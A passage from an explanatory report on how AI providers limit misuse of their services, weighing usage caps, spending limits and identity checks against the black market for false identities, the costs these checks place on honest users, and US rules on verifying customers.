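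For ordinary spam, the most useful combination is probably a low usage limit for new accounts, with a waiting period and an identity check before the limit rises. API keys need hard spending limits by default, which their owners can raise. For dangerous tasks, whatever the provider charges, it has to screen every request and give the riskiest answers only to people it has vetted.

### Do stricter checks create a market for false identities?

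Qian argues that each new control on access has created a business that gets around it. Phone checks led to services that supply foreign numbers in bulk. Face checks led to AI-generated documents and to agents who recruit real people in poorer countries. She points to a black market around Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises to prove they were human. Dealers there sold scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30.

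This harms people who never use the AI service. A dealer can resell the same face to open a fraudulent bank account, and the person it belongs to may be blamed. The provider doesn't bear that harm, so it may order more checks than would be best for everyone.

A check can still reduce misuse if false identities cost money. Suppose the check raises the cost of an account from $1 to $30, and misusers respond by opening 2,000 accounts instead of 20,000. They now spend $60,000 on identities, three times as much as before, but have a tenth of the accounts. The check could therefore work, as the provider says, even if the market for false identities grows, as Qian says.

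The effect again depends on how much each account earns. Paying $30 per identity would hurt a reseller who spreads work thinly across many accounts, because $43 of tokens resold at 14 cents on the dollar brings in only about $6. It would barely affect someone making $1,400 a month from a $200 plan.

Resellers would probably respond by using fewer accounts and sending more traffic through each. Those accounts would be easier to notice, and each ban would cost the reseller more. An identity check is therefore most useful when the provider also caps volume and closes abusive accounts quickly. The $30 price is for iris scans, though, and an identity that passes Anthropic's document and selfie check may cost more or less.

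### Costs to honest users

Metered bills can grow unexpectedly large without any crime. *I spent $200 a month to SEO-poison Google search results* (Yue, 2026) describes a demonstration website where a model generated each page when a visitor opened it. Google's web crawler kept following the new links, and Yue found a $600 charge on his card. A $50 spending limit would have taken the site offline instead. That is fine for a demonstration, but for a shop, going offline could be worse than the bill.

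Prepayment avoids surprises like this, but customers can lose money they don't use. Google and Anthropic API credit expires after a year, and neither company normally refunds it. A student who buys Google's $10 minimum and uses only $2 of it before it expires has effectively paid five times the list price. From 7 December 2026, new usage credits on Claude subscriptions will generally expire after a year too.

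Limits based on account history are hardest on new customers. In *Gemini API billing account is stuck on Paid Tier 1*, a start-up reports that Google paused its service at the $250 cap, although the start-up had used far more than the $100 needed for the next tier. It was paying with Google's start-up credits and didn't know whether they counted as payment. A student who spends $20 per program searching open-source software for security flaws could search 25 programs a month under Anthropic's $500 cap. The student can ask for a higher limit but may have more trouble than a company's security team proving that the work is legitimate.

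Card and document checks exclude some people. Anthropic doesn't accept student cards, photocopies, digital driving licences or temporary paper IDs, so someone waiting for a replacement licence may have no ID it accepts. Providers that require a bank card also exclude people who don't have one.

Identity checks also collect data that people can't replace if it leaks. Persona records the geometry of the user's face, which counts as biometric data, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data and uses it only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations. A journalist or political activist may still decide not to use the service rather than submit a passport photo.

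### Legal rules on knowing the customer

Recent US state laws on frontier AI focus on how companies manage their models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Companies can meet these requirements without verifying their customers' identities.

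Two earlier proposals for customer checks dealt with people who rent computing power, and neither would clearly have covered a spammer who subscribes to a finished model. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large AI training runs, but it had not issued a final rule by mid-2025. California's SB 1047 would have made operators of large computing clusters identify customers who rented enough computing power to train the most advanced models, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

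AI companies therefore decide most of these checks for themselves, and a company with strict checks risks losing customers to its rivals. A law requiring every provider to run the same checks would remove that disadvantage. But honest people without an accepted document then couldn't switch to a more lenient company, and some would probably turn to resellers.
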